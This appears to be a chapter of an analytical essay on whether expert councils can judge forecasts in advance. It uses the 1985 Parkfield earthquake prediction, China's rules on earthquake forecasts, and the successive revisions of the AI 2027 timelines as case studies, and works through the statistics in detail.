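Critics from the other side worry that a panel would be too calm. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, in *Climate change prediction* (2013), compared past projections of climate change with what followed. They concluded that scientists, especially when writing large assessments, had underestimated the effects more often than overestimated them. They attributed this to the value scientists place on restraint and moderation, and called the tendency "erring on the side of least drama".

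An expert panel can understate a danger by leaving out whatever its members can't agree on. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change projected that the sea would rise 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s, but it excluded any future acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, which scientists couldn't yet model. The panel explained the omission in its report, but anyone who saw only the range could have taken 59 centimetres for the worst case.

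Committees can also understate a danger by the way they combine opinions. Suppose the nine members of an AI council privately put the chance of transformative AI by 2030 at 2%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 8%, 20%, 40% and 50%. The average is 15% and the median is 5%, and the strongest statement that all nine would sign is "at least 2%". If some precaution is worth taking when the chance is above 10%, an official who used the average would take it, but one who used the median or the agreed statement would not.

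The blogger Fabius Maximus, in *Do scientists play dumb on climate change?* (2015), objected to Oreskes's claim that scientists underestimate the threat. He wrote that she was calling them incompetent if they do so in their research, and irresponsible if they do so in public. But in the example of the nine members, the committee would understate the average view even if every member were competent and honest.

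A more serious weakness is that Brysse and colleagues relied on a limited set of cases from one field, and they acknowledged some overestimates even there. The 2007 climate assessment included a claim, later withdrawn, that Himalayan glaciers could vanish by 2035, and the National Academy panel of 1976 was far too optimistic about earthquake prediction. Nobody should therefore assume that an AI council's figures would be too low, or adjust them upward for that reason. The safer remedy is for the council to publish each member's estimate beside the agreed one, so that readers can see how much the members disagree.

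### When only the state may speak

A government that has an official body to speak about a danger may try to stop others from speaking about it. China's controls on earthquake predictions are the extreme case. In 1974 its government circulated a forecast of large earthquakes in the north of the country. *State Council Document No.69* (1974) told local officials that the earthquakes "may or may not occur", that they should prepare as if one were coming, and that they should minimise panic. This was sensible advice, but the State Council's 1998 regulations on earthquake forecasts restricted who could announce predictions.

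| Stage | Rule in the 1998 regulations |
| --- | --- |
| Someone makes a prediction | They must report it in writing to the earthquake authorities. They may not spread it to the public or send it abroad, except in academic exchanges on longer-term trends. |
| Experts review an official forecast | They consider its scientific basis, how to announce it, and its likely social and economic effects. |
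| The review ends | Nobody may spread the forecast or the result of the review. |
| The government announces a forecast | The State Council or a provincial government normally does this, and news media must follow the official version. |
| The period passes without an earthquake | The government that issued a short-term forecast must publicly cancel or extend it. |

China's earthquake law, as revised in 2008, lets scientists publish their own research on long- and medium-term trends but still bans spreading other predictions, with police penalties if doing so disturbs public order. In 2021, legislators in Jiangsu province considered a similar monopoly on the alerts sent seconds before shaking arrives, according to *Jiangsu to regulate management of earthquake early warning*.

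The rules have a rationale, since false predictions are expensive and officials are less likely to miss a good one if everyone must report to the same authorities. AI forecasters could usefully adopt the duty to cancel a failed forecast in public. But because the authorities may not release the result of a review, residents who have heard a rumour can't learn that experts examined it and found nothing. The reviewers also judge the science and the social effects together, so they could hold back a sound forecast because it would be disruptive. An AI council might face the same pressure if its verdict could move share prices.

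American earthquake councils cannot stop anyone from publishing a prediction, as James Whitcomb and Vladimir Keilis-Borok both did. A council could still crowd out other voices if reporters and ministers stopped listening to anyone else. That would be a particular loss in AI, where a small group of outsiders published the influential AI 2027 scenario. To reduce that risk, a council could publish its reasons and dissents and let its members speak for themselves.

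### The vote on the United Nations panel

A panel can also become politically contested before it has published anything. In February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the 40 people whom the secretary-general had recommended for the UN's scientific panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (United Nations, *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 2026). The other 72 of the 193 member states did not vote.

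The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid, and not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. She also said that AI governance was "not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", as reported in Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. These objections are to the institution and would apply however good its science was. The panel assesses research and has no power to regulate.

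Other governments had their own concerns. Ukraine said the expert Russia nominated had close ties to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. China wanted the panel to treat help for developing countries as a core issue. Britain urged the members to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreements.

Much of this trouble is specific to the UN. A national council like NEPEC would not raise questions of sovereignty, and nobody would choose its members to balance regions of the world. But a finding that transformative AI was two years away could support either an international pause or a race to get there first, so politicians would have strong reasons to influence who sat on a national council too. Seismologists have mostly avoided this pressure because few politicians have a stake in when an earthquake happens.

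Politics would still play a part without a panel. A minister with no official experts to consult can pick whichever forecaster agrees with him, and no published procedure would expose the choice. Britain's request is a good answer to political influence on a national council too, especially if the rules are set before anyone knows which forecast will be reviewed.

### Preparing without a date

Critics instead favour preparation that is worthwhile whatever the forecast. For earthquakes, this mainly means strong buildings. Even China, which has many rules about predictions, requires new buildings to resist earthquakes and holds schools and hospitals to a higher standard than nearby buildings.

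Narayanan and Kapoor want AI policies that fit a range of estimates of extinction risk and do more good than harm even if that risk is negligible. Their wider view, set out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), is that AI is a technology like electricity or the internet, not a separate superintelligent species. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan call advanced AI transformative and write that resilience, now the most neglected defence, "must become central".

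Whether such a policy can do without forecasts depends on the step. The sums below are invented.

| Step | Net gain if transformative AI arrives by 2030 | Net gain if it arrives much later | Pays above what chance of arrival by 2030? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fix security flaws in hospital computers | $6 billion | $2 billion | Any |
| Build a plant that can make new vaccines quickly | $9 billion | $1 billion | Any |
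| Retrain a million office workers now | $10 billion | −$4 billion | 29% |
| Pause the training of larger models for three months | $300 billion | −$200 billion | 40% |

The first two steps are worth their cost whenever transformative AI arrives, so a government could approve both without consulting any forecaster. If it could afford only one, it would need a probability. The vaccine plant is the better choice if the chance of arrival by 2030 is above 25%, and the hospital computers are better if it is below. Decisions about strengthening buildings also depend on a probability. Strengthening the imaginary town's school was worthwhile, but the same work would lose money in a town with half the risk. Engineers need an estimate of the long-term earthquake rate to decide where to build strongly, which is why Geller and colleagues wanted seismologists to keep producing one.

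Narayanan and Kapoor's approach also relies on having enough time to prepare. With Rishi Bommasani, they write that people and organisations change slowly, which will limit the pace of social change more than progress in AI capabilities will. There is good precedent for this, since factories took decades to benefit from electricity. But *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint article with their opponents, records that the AI 2027 team expects AI to transform the world radically within the next decade. *ai is not normal technology* attributes the popularity of *AI as Normal Technology* to readers' wish that it were true, but that wish is no evidence that the essay is false.

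The claim that society will change slowly is itself a forecast. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan seem to recognise this, because they are founding a research organisation and say that adapting to AI will require evidence on how fast AI spreads and whether it could start improving itself. A government that adopted their approach would base its timetable on their forecast. If change came faster than they expect, its preparations would come too late, so it would have as much reason to have their forecast checked as anyone else's.

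## Can experts judge a forecast in advance? The Parkfield experiment

A review council has to judge forecasts before the event. Endorsing a forecast is a harder test of its judgment than rejecting one, because a rejection nearly always looks right afterwards. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment*, NEPEC approved a prediction for the first time in 1985, and CEPEC later did the same. The prediction was that an earthquake of about magnitude 6 would strike before 1993 near Parkfield, a ranching settlement on the San Andreas Fault between San Francisco and Los Angeles.

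### An earthquake about every 22 years

| Event | Date | Years since the previous one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | January 1857 | |
| 2 | February 1881 | 24 |
| 3 | March 1901 | 20 |
| 4 | March 1922 | 21 |
| 5 | June 1934 | 12 |
| 6 | June 1966 | 32 |

The average gap between the earthquakes is 21.9 years. William Bakun and Allan Lindh, two seismologists at the USGS, thought this regularity had a physical cause. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (1985), they argued that this stretch of fault produces a characteristic earthquake, one that repeats with the same size, place and type of movement. They had good evidence that the later earthquakes were alike. The 1934 and 1966 earthquakes started at the same point, broke the same 20 to 25 kilometres of fault towards the southeast, and came 17 minutes after magnitude 5.1 foreshocks. Seismograms from several continents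 showed that the 1922 earthquake was about the same size.

The evidence for the earlier events was thinner. No seismograms fix the location of the 1881 or 1901 earthquakes, and the 1857 entry refers to foreshocks of a much larger earthquake that broke the fault farther south. Bakun and Lindh concluded only that the sparse reports were consistent with the same pattern.

They also had to explain the 1934 earthquake, which came about ten years early. In their model, plate movement loads the fault at 2.8 centimetres a year and each earthquake releases 60 centimetres, so the fault needs about 21 years to recover. By 1934 it had built up only about 34 centimetres, but a cluster of smaller shocks set it off anyway. It released the usual 60 centimetres and started the next cycle 26 centimetres short. It then needed 86 centimetres, or about 31 years of loading, and the next earthquake came after 32.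 The explanation fits well, but they already knew about the exception it was meant to explain. Under the model, a characteristic Parkfield earthquake could come early but never late.

### One straight line, with and without 1934

Bakun and Lindh predicted the next date by fitting a straight line to the dates against the event numbers. With all six events the best line is

date = 1837.6 + 20.8 × event number

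which puts the seventh event at 1983.2, or early 1983. If 1934 is left out and 1966 keeps its number, the line becomes

date = 1836.2 + 21.7 × event number

and the seventh event falls at the beginning of 1988. Anyone can repeat the exercise by leaving out each of the other events instead.

| Event left out | Date the line gives for the seventh event |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1983.2 |
| 1857 | 1982.3 |
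| 1881 | 1983.6 |
| 1901 | 1983.1 |
| 1922 | 1982.8 |
| 1934 | 1988.0 |
| 1966 | 1977.6 |

By the time NEPEC took up the prediction in November 1984, six of these seven dates had passed. The forecast of a coming earthquake therefore depended on leaving out 1934, which in turn depended on the explanation for that year's earthquake.

Leaving it out also made the forecast look far more precise. The other five dates lie very close to their line, with a typical scatter (s) of 1.1 years. The usual formula for the error in predicting a new point is

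s × √(1 + 1/n + (x − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

where n is the number of points, x is the event number being predicted and x̄ is the average of the event numbers used. For the seventh event this gives 1.1 × √(1 + 0.2 + 0.98), or about 1.6 years. Five points and two fitted quantities leave three degrees of freedom, for which a 95% range needs a multiplier of 3.18. The result is 1988.0 ± 5.2 years, which is the window in the published paper.

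| Method | 95% window |
| --- | --- |
| Draft paper given to NEPEC: twice the average miss, without 1934 | 1986 to 1989 |
| Published paper: the formula above, without 1934 | late 1982 to early 1993 |
| The same formula with all six events | 1966 to 1999 |
| Each gap treated as a random draw from the same distribution | 1966 to 2010 |

The last row drops the straight line's assumption that earthquakes follow a fixed schedule, in which one late earthquake doesn't delay the next. If each gap is instead independent, the forecast is 21.9 years after 1966, and the error depends on the spread of the gaps, which have a standard deviation of about 7 years. A window from 1966 to 2010 would have been no use for deciding when to watch the fault, but it fairly reflects how precisely a sixth gap can be predicted from five.

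### The council's review

NEPEC met at Menlo Park, California, on 16 November 1984. *Minutes of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council* (Shearer, 1985) shows that the members spent much of the day discussing what kind of council they wanted to be. Thomas McEvilly said they had to choose between being an "impartial jury" and an "activist participant". John Davies thought an active council could become less impartial, and Keiiti Aki suggested that scientists argue for and against each prediction while the council listened. The council decided to become more active.

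Lindh then handed out the draft paper and presented the forecast. Nobody acted as the opponent. Aki called it a good approach and said that an earthquake would occur there. James Dieterich mentioned the benefits for public education, William Ellsworth wanted to discuss what probability should trigger a prediction, and Robert Wallace proposed that the council decide that day, as a rehearsal for a formal warning. The draft gave both the 1983 and the 1988 dates, but the minutes don't show anyone asking about the choice between them. The council endorsed "the general aspects" of a prediction of magnitude 6 by 1988, give or take four years.

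Some members had professional ties to the forecasters. McEvilly and Bakun had written the study of Parkfield's recurring earthquakes together, and Ellsworth headed the USGS branch that employed both Bakun and Lindh. Six of the eleven council members present worked for the USGS.

The forecast was stated with more confidence as it reached the public. On 4 April 1985 the director of the USGS wrote to California's emergency office that the earthquake had a 95% probability of occurring between 1985 and 1993, and that the evidence did not warrant a formal hazard warning. The letter is reprinted in Shearer's minutes of the March 1985 meeting. The USGS press release, *Studies Forecasting Moderate Earthquake Near Parkfield, Calif. Receive Official Endorsement* (1985), gave the probability as "over 90 percent" and said that both councils had accepted the forecast. In July, NEPEC's chairman, Lynn Sykes,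 was still writing "±4 years".

The paper came out in *Science* that August. In a note at the end, Bakun and Lindh wrote that the 95% calculation had "extremely limited" significance because the sample was so small. They gave two alternatives. An analysis Lindh had published in 1983 implied a 67% chance by the spring of 1993. If earthquakes struck at random at the average rate, the chance over the same 8.2 years was 1 − e^(−8.2/21.9), or 31%. The state had received only the 95% figure.

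### Instruments and alerts

The USGS and its partners wanted to record whatever happened on the fault just before the earthquake. There had been hints of early movement in 1966, when an irrigation pipe across the fault broke about nine hours before the main shock and visitors noticed fresh cracks in the ground 12 days before it. Bakun and Lindh called early slip on the fault an "optimistic interpretation", since the pipe could have been under strain for years.

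| Instrument | What it would detect |
| --- | --- |
| Seismographs | Small earthquakes near the expected starting point, with automatic location within minutes |
| Creepmeters | A few millimetres of slip at the surface |
| Two-colour laser | Changes of about 1 millimetre in lines 5 to 8 kilometres long |
| Borehole strainmeters | Changes in the volume of the rock of about one part in a billion over a few hours |
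| Water wells | Squeezing or stretching of the rock, which moves the water level |
| Strong-motion recorders | The shaking during the earthquake itself |

In July 1985 NEPEC reviewed how to turn these signals into a warning. According to Shearer's minutes, Dieterich expected the data to be complicated when the moment came, with little or no time to discuss them. He and Robert Wesson wanted the scientists to work out their responses beforehand. The USGS drew up a plan with four levels, from D up to A. At level A it would notify California's emergency office, which would warn the public without waiting for a council to meet.

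The probabilities behind the levels were uncertain from the start. At the same meeting Lindh reported that his criteria would have raised about three alarms a year, or about 25 by 1992. If one of the 25 was the real foreshock, each alarm had a 4% chance of being it, or 2% if only half of Parkfield's earthquakes have foreshocks. Lucile Jones instead counted how often past Parkfield shocks of each size had been foreshocks, and got 40% for magnitude 4 and 80% for magnitude 5 or more, against about 6% for southern California as a whole. Her criteria differed from Lindh's, so the figures don't directly contradict each other. But only two Parkfield earthquakes, those of 1934 and 1966, had known foreshocks, so percentages based on them could change a great deal with a third.

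The USGS had even less data for the other instruments. According to its table of criteria, it had too little data on creep for a formal analysis, so it set the probabilities by matching each signal to an earthquake that was about as unusual.

In October 1992, with a little over two months of the window left, an earthquake of magnitude 4.7 struck near the expected starting point. The USGS declared its first level A alert and gave a 37% chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake within 72 hours. California warned the public, but no such earthquake came in that time. A magnitude 4.8 earthquake in November 1993 led to another level A alert, again with no magnitude 6 earthquake in the next 72 hours. If 37% was right, two such misses would happen about 40% of the time, so they were weak evidence that 37% was too high. But part of the 37% came from the long-term forecast, which had failed by the time of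 the second alert. Michael and Jones (1995), in *A Reevaluation of the Seismicity Alert Probabilities at Parkfield, California*, recalculated the alert probabilities and got lower ones.

### The window closes

*Parkfield Earthquake looks to be on schedule* (1986), an article in a USGS magazine, reported that the prediction "appears to be holding up well". The predicted earthquake had not yet occurred, so the forecast could not be checked against the outcome. At that stage, the most useful way to check it was to criticize its reasoning.

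James Savage, a geophysicist at the USGS, criticized the Parkfield forecast before its deadline in *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council* (1991). He called the forecast's treatment of the 1934 earthquake ad hoc. He wrote that a less contrived forecast would have given about a 60% chance of an earthquake from 1985 to 1993, give or take 20 points, and about a 30% chance for the three years from 1990.

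The window closed in January 1993 without the earthquake. That May, Savage (1993) pointed out in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy* that the deadline had been wrong. The 95% window ran from late 1982 to early 1993, but everyone knew in 1985 that the earthquake hadn't happened, so half of the 5% chance of error was assigned to an earthquake before the window opened, which had already been ruled out. A one-sided limit uses a multiplier of 2.35 instead of 3.18, so it ends 3.8 years after the start of 1988, in October 1991. Savage added that even if the earthquake came soon, simpler explanations would account for it better than the one behind the prediction.

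The quiet window was stronger evidence than most failed predictions provide, because the forecast had been so confident. The official figure of 95% for an earthquake left a 5% chance of a quiet window, compared with 40% by Savage's estimate and 69% by the constant-rate estimate. The outcome therefore favoured Savage over the official figure by 8 to 1, and the constant rate over it by about 14 to 1. An earthquake in the window would have favoured the official figure over the constant rate by only 3 to 1, yet it would probably have convinced nearly everyone that the method worked.

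NEPEC set up a working group to decide what to do with the experiment. In the USGS report *Earthquake Research at Parkfield 1993 and Beyond* (1993), the group recommended continuing, because it considered Parkfield still the best place known for recording an earthquake with instruments already around it. This turned out to be good advice, as the instruments recorded an earthquake there 11 years later. Evelyn Roeloffs and John Langbein of the USGS concluded in *The earthquake prediction experiment at Parkfield, California* (1994) that another earthquake soon still seemed likely, but that the studies behind the 95% forecast had been "over-simplified".

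### The earthquake of 2004

An earthquake of magnitude 6.0 struck Parkfield on 28 September 2004, more than 38 years after the previous one and nearly 17 years after the predicted date. It was about the predicted size and broke about the predicted stretch of fault. But it started at the southeastern end and ran northwest, the opposite direction to the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes. No magnitude 5 foreshock came 17 minutes before it.

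The instruments recorded the earthquake in great detail but detected no clear warning beforehand. Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues (2005), in *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, concluded that reliable short-term prediction "still is not achievable" and that seismologists should work on better forecasts of how strongly the ground will shake and where. This was a change of advice for Bakun, who had helped make the original prediction. Other earthquakes may have precursors, but Parkfield shows that a magnitude 6 earthquake can happen without any that a dense network would notice. That makes it hard to run a warning system that depends on them.

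David Jackson and Yan Kagan of the University of California, Los Angeles, disputed that the prediction had merely been late. In *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* (2006), they argued that it had been too vague in several respects to count as a prediction, and that an earthquake fitting its general description was reasonably likely to occur by chance. If earthquakes occurred at random at a constant average rate of one every 21.9 years, a gap of 38 years or more would occur about 17% of the time, so the long wait would not be unusual.

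Jackson and Kagan also thought that the data were selected and possibly biased because researchers had taken them out of context. California has many stretches of fault, and a few will have evenly spaced earthquakes by luck. If seismologists looked at 20 stretches and each had a 1 in 20 chance of appearing regular by luck, they would find at least one about 64% of the time. A calculation that uses only that stretch and ignores the other 19 will overstate the evidence for regularity. Later versions of the characteristic-earthquake model allow neighbouring stretches to affect each other, but Jackson and Kagan noted that the extra parameters make these versions harder to prove wrong.

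### What the council could have known in 1984

The council could have raised much of this criticism with Lindh at the meeting, because it required only information the council already had.

| Question | Answer available in November 1984 |
| --- | --- |
| What date does the line give with 1934 included? | 1983, which had passed |
| How wide is the window with 1934 included? | More than 30 years |
| What is the chance if earthquakes strike at random? | About 31% by early 1993 |
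| Did the 1983 Coalinga earthquake change the stress on the fault? | Unknown, but instruments at Parkfield had changed their behaviour |
| What would count as a failure? | Not stated in full |

The magnitude 6.7 Coalinga earthquake struck about 40 kilometres from Parkfield in May 1983. The creepmeter above the expected starting point of the next Parkfield earthquake then recorded the fault slipping backwards until August 1984. The forecast assumed a steady load on the fault, and the backward slip was evidence that the load could be disturbed. Bakun and Lindh acknowledged in their paper that they didn't know how Coalinga had affected the timing, but they didn't widen the forecast window to allow for it.

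Asking about failure would have exposed the vagueness that Jackson and Kagan complained about. The council endorsed magnitude 6, while the press release said 5.5 to 6. Nobody had settled whether an earthquake would count if its magnitude was 5.4 or if it started at the wrong end of the fault. NEPEC put this kind of question to Keilis-Borok in 1988, when it spent two days pinning down what he was predicting. The members knew how to ask such questions, but in 1984 they were reviewing colleagues whose project most of them wanted to succeed, and they mostly discussed how to use the forecast.

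One defence of the council comes from Andrew Michael (1992), a USGS seismologist, who wrote in an internet newsgroup as the deadline approached that the experiment's purpose had always been to record an earthquake, not to test the characteristic-earthquake idea. He said that every statistical model put Parkfield at the top of the list of likely places for an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more. He also defended the data against Tousson Toppozada of the state's geological survey, who had reported other early earthquakes near Parkfield and thought that activity had been declining since 1857. Michael replied that Toppozada's method, which relied on reports of damage, gave unequal sizes for the three earthquakes that seismographs had shown to be equal.

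Michael's main point, which separates the place from the date, is sound. The predicted place was robust because it was the same under every model, while the date was fragile because it depended on one model and one omitted event. The council served officials deciding where to put instruments well, since they needed only the place. Officials deciding whether to spend money on emergency plans before 1993 needed the date, and the council should have told them that the chance of the earthquake happening by then could be anywhere from about 30% to 95%, depending on untested assumptions.

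Michael recalled that Savage, in a talk, had blamed only NEPEC, for not weighing the alternatives carefully enough. By then the council was sending its latest probability reports to four statisticians who had not worked on them, a sensible remedy for what went wrong in 1984. Savage's own record is also encouraging, because he published his 60% estimate more than a year before the deadline, and a statistician hired in 1984 could have reached a similar figure.

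The experiment achieved a good deal even though the forecast date was wrong. According to Bakun and colleagues, the 2004 earthquake was the first to strike in the middle of a dense network built to record it. USGS's *September 28, 2004—M 6.0 earthquake captured* reports that more than 100 researchers had taken part since 1985. California gained a detailed procedure for passing scientific alerts to the public, and used it twice. Schorlemmer and Wiemer (2005), in *Microseismicity data forecast rupture area*, found that the sizes of tiny earthquakes over the preceding decades showed which part of the fault would break, though they published this after the earthquake. Researchers still work at Parkfield, and a 2026 workshop report for SCEC, California's earthquake research centre, reviews the instruments there and discusses what to study next.

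### Trends that rest on few points

Parkfield suggests several checks for any forecast that extends a trend. The quickest is to refit the trend with each point left out in turn. If one omission moves the date by years, the forecast depends heavily on that point, and reviewers should examine the reason for including or excluding it. The reason may be good, but if the forecasters thought of it after seeing that the point didn't fit, reviewers should also ask for the result with that point treated like the others.

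A second check is to look for assumptions that narrow the forecast window. At Parkfield, the published formula allowed for the scatter of the points around the line, but not for the possibility that the line was the wrong model. Treating the gaps between earthquakes as independent roughly quadrupled the window. No formula can make this correction, because experts have to judge which other models are plausible.

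The same checks apply to forecasts that extend a trend in AI capabilities. A trend through 15 record-setting models may contain less information than one through 15 independent points, since one company may have made several of the models with similar methods. Forecasters may also extend the trend much farther than Bakun and Lindh, who extended theirs by one earthquake. A mechanism for the trend can help, but Bakun and Lindh also had a mechanism, which even explained the exception. It would have been better evidence if it had predicted something new before the council relied on it.

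### Evidence that would settle the question

Critics of review can argue that the Parkfield prediction, the only dated one the council endorsed in its early years, failed. Supporters can reply that its flaws were visible in advance and that an outside reviewer would have caught them. Parkfield is a single case, so settling the disagreement would require testing reviewers on many forecasts.

One test of reviewers could be finished in a month. Organisers would collect forecasts and plant known flaws in half of them, such as an omitted data point or a forecast window that is too narrow. They would then count how many flaws the reviewers found and how many sound forecasts they wrongly rejected. The wrong rejections matter as much as the flaws found, since a panel that objects to everything would find every flaw. The test would measure whether reviewers can spot bad reasoning, but not whether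 forecasts with good reasoning come true more often.

To test whether experts can judge a forecast in advance, a panel would have to record its judgements before the outcomes are known. Suppose it looks at 40 pairs of forecasts, each pair covering the same events, and picks the forecast in each pair that it expects to score better. It is right 28 times. We can then compare the hypothesis that the panel picks correctly 70% of the time with the hypothesis that it is guessing. Each correct pick multiplies the odds in favour of skill by 0.7/0.5, or 1.4, and each wrong one multiplies them by 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. Together, the picks favour skill by 1.4²⁸ × 0.6¹², or about 27 to 1. If the panel got 20 right, the evidence would favour guessing by about 33 to 1.

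Seismologists could run this test by asking a panel to rank the models that CSEP evaluates before each new round of scoring. AI forecasters could run it with questions that resolve within a year. Each panel should also have to beat a simple rule, such as always choosing the forecast closest to the long-term rate or the existing trend. At Parkfield, the simple rule gave a probability of 31%, and the panel would have done better using it.

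## How AI forecasts and their critics have fared

An official council endorsed the Parkfield earthquake forecast, and critics described its flaws only years later. AI 2027 had no official reviewers, but critics examined its models within months. Its dates have since been revised several times, which makes it the best available example of review without a council.

The AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario AI 2027 in April 2025. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, month by month. The company's AI takes over coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In one of the two endings, AI then kills humanity.

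### The forecast of April 2025

The main forecast behind the story was the arrival date of a superhuman coder, an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, much faster and more cheaply. The authors used two models. One extended METR's trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. The other estimated when AI would master a benchmark of AI research tasks, then added time for the abilities that the benchmark doesn't cover. The forecasting company FutureSearch used the same models and reached a much later date, 2032. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) attributes the later date to research bottlenecks, commercial distractions at the companies and government intervention.

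In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the models. One version of the time-horizon model assumed that each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes d months, all later doublings, however many there are, bring the total to

d + 0.9d + 0.81d + … = 10d

If the first doubling takes five months, the task length becomes infinite after 50 months. AI that can now do 15-minute tasks reaches month-long tasks after about 31 months, and AI that can do only 15-second tasks reaches them after about 40. Starting with tasks 60 times shorter therefore delays month-long tasks by only nine months, compared with 30 if every doubling took five months. titotal objected that the dates depended mostly on the assumed shape of the curve and hardly at all on what AI could do.

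titotal also found that a curve the authors had circulated didn't come from their model. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, acknowledge the error. By their measure, task lengths grew at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the model itself. The criticism was right, and the model had predicted this trend better than its authors' own graph did.

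A council that met in the summer of 2025 could have established all of this. It could also have asked what the "2027" in the title meant. It was the year the authors thought most likely, not the year by which they gave the event an even chance. If a forecaster gives 5% to 2026, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 12% to 2029 and the rest to later years, the most likely year is 2027, but the chance of the event by the end of 2027 is only 25%, and the halfway point falls in 2029. A minister told this in 2025 would have known that even the authors thought a later date quite likely. The council might have concluded that superhuman coders by 2027 were possible, but that nobody had shown them to be likely.

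### The dates slip and return

Over 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2029, citing better models and slightly slower progress than he had expected. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who had called AI 2027 a work of fiction with thin logic, announced the change in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. Marcus reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser, felt misled. Marcus concluded that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was "NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term".

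Neither reaction fit the evidence available then. The year 2027 hadn't arrived, so no forecast had failed. A median of late 2029 also left a substantial chance that the event would happen before January 2029, when the president's term ends. Krishnan needed someone to tell him that the 2027 date had become less likely but was still too likely to ignore. Instead, he learned of the change from an online argument, where the authors' critics explained it.

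In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025 and estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

| Measure | AI 2027 | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

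The 65% pace is an average over categories of prediction. Averaging over the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors thought those two figures less reliable, but the choice matters because it changes the dates forecast for events in the scenario. Dividing the time from April 2025 to an event by the pace gives the new time to that event, also counted from April 2025.

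| Pace | Coding fully automated | Superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% (the scenario) | January 2027 | December 2027 |
| 90% | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| 75% | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |

Reviewers in February could have told a minister that the scenario was running months or about a year late, and that the authors had chosen one of their slower measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and allowing for this moved the dates in the last row to mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July more data had raised the estimated pace to about 75%, and in August they put it at 70% to 90%.

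The table gives each forecaster's median date for AI that automates coding. The AI Futures Project now defines this as the point at which a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI coding tools.

| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | FutureSearch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | 2031 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | |

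The April change had two main causes, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). New models had continued a faster trend, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered his estimate of the task length required for automated coding from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

Reviewers could have separated the effects of these two changes with a short calculation. At the time, AI could do tasks of about 1.5 hours with 80% reliability. Reaching three working years (6,000 hours) takes 12 doublings, or 66 months at the old rate and 48 at the new one. Reaching one working year takes 10.4 doublings, or 42 months at the new rate. The faster rate, which came from measurements anyone could check, therefore moved the forecast about 18 months earlier, and the lower threshold, based on one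 man's impression of one model, moved it another six. The full model includes other effects and gives earlier dates, but these proportions help in judging how far to trust the revision.

FutureSearch moved its own date by only a year, although it found the year's events uncomfortably close to the scenario. In the scenario, a model becomes good at hacking as a side effect of learning to code, and in April 2026 Anthropic reported that this had happened with its Claude Mythos Preview. FutureSearch also admitted that a scenario is hard to score because nobody can count how many details were right.

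### A new method, then a surprise

In August the authors added a way to forecast automated coding that avoids arguments over task length. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, start from how much AI speeds up software engineers. If u is the speed-up today, U is the speed-up that automated coding implies, and the quantity (u − 1) doubles every d months, the waiting time is

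d × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5, which gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months. Changing u alone changes this result considerably.

| Speed-up in August 2026 | Where the figure comes from | Date of automated coding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.04 | The low end of a METR study, which METR thinks is biased downwards | Spring 2030 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's own estimate | May 2028 |
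| 4 | A survey of Anthropic's staff, who may exaggerate | September 2027 |

The authors were somewhat reassured that this method, the older one and a third based on revenue gave similar dates. A reviewer would ask how independent the three methods were, since the same people chose the inputs to all of them. The reviewer would also ask for a better measurement of u, because the available figures allow dates up to two and a half years apart.

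On 10 November, 86 days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published far earlier dates in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. This milestone is harder than automated coding, and is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given even odds of reaching it by about the end of 2028. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

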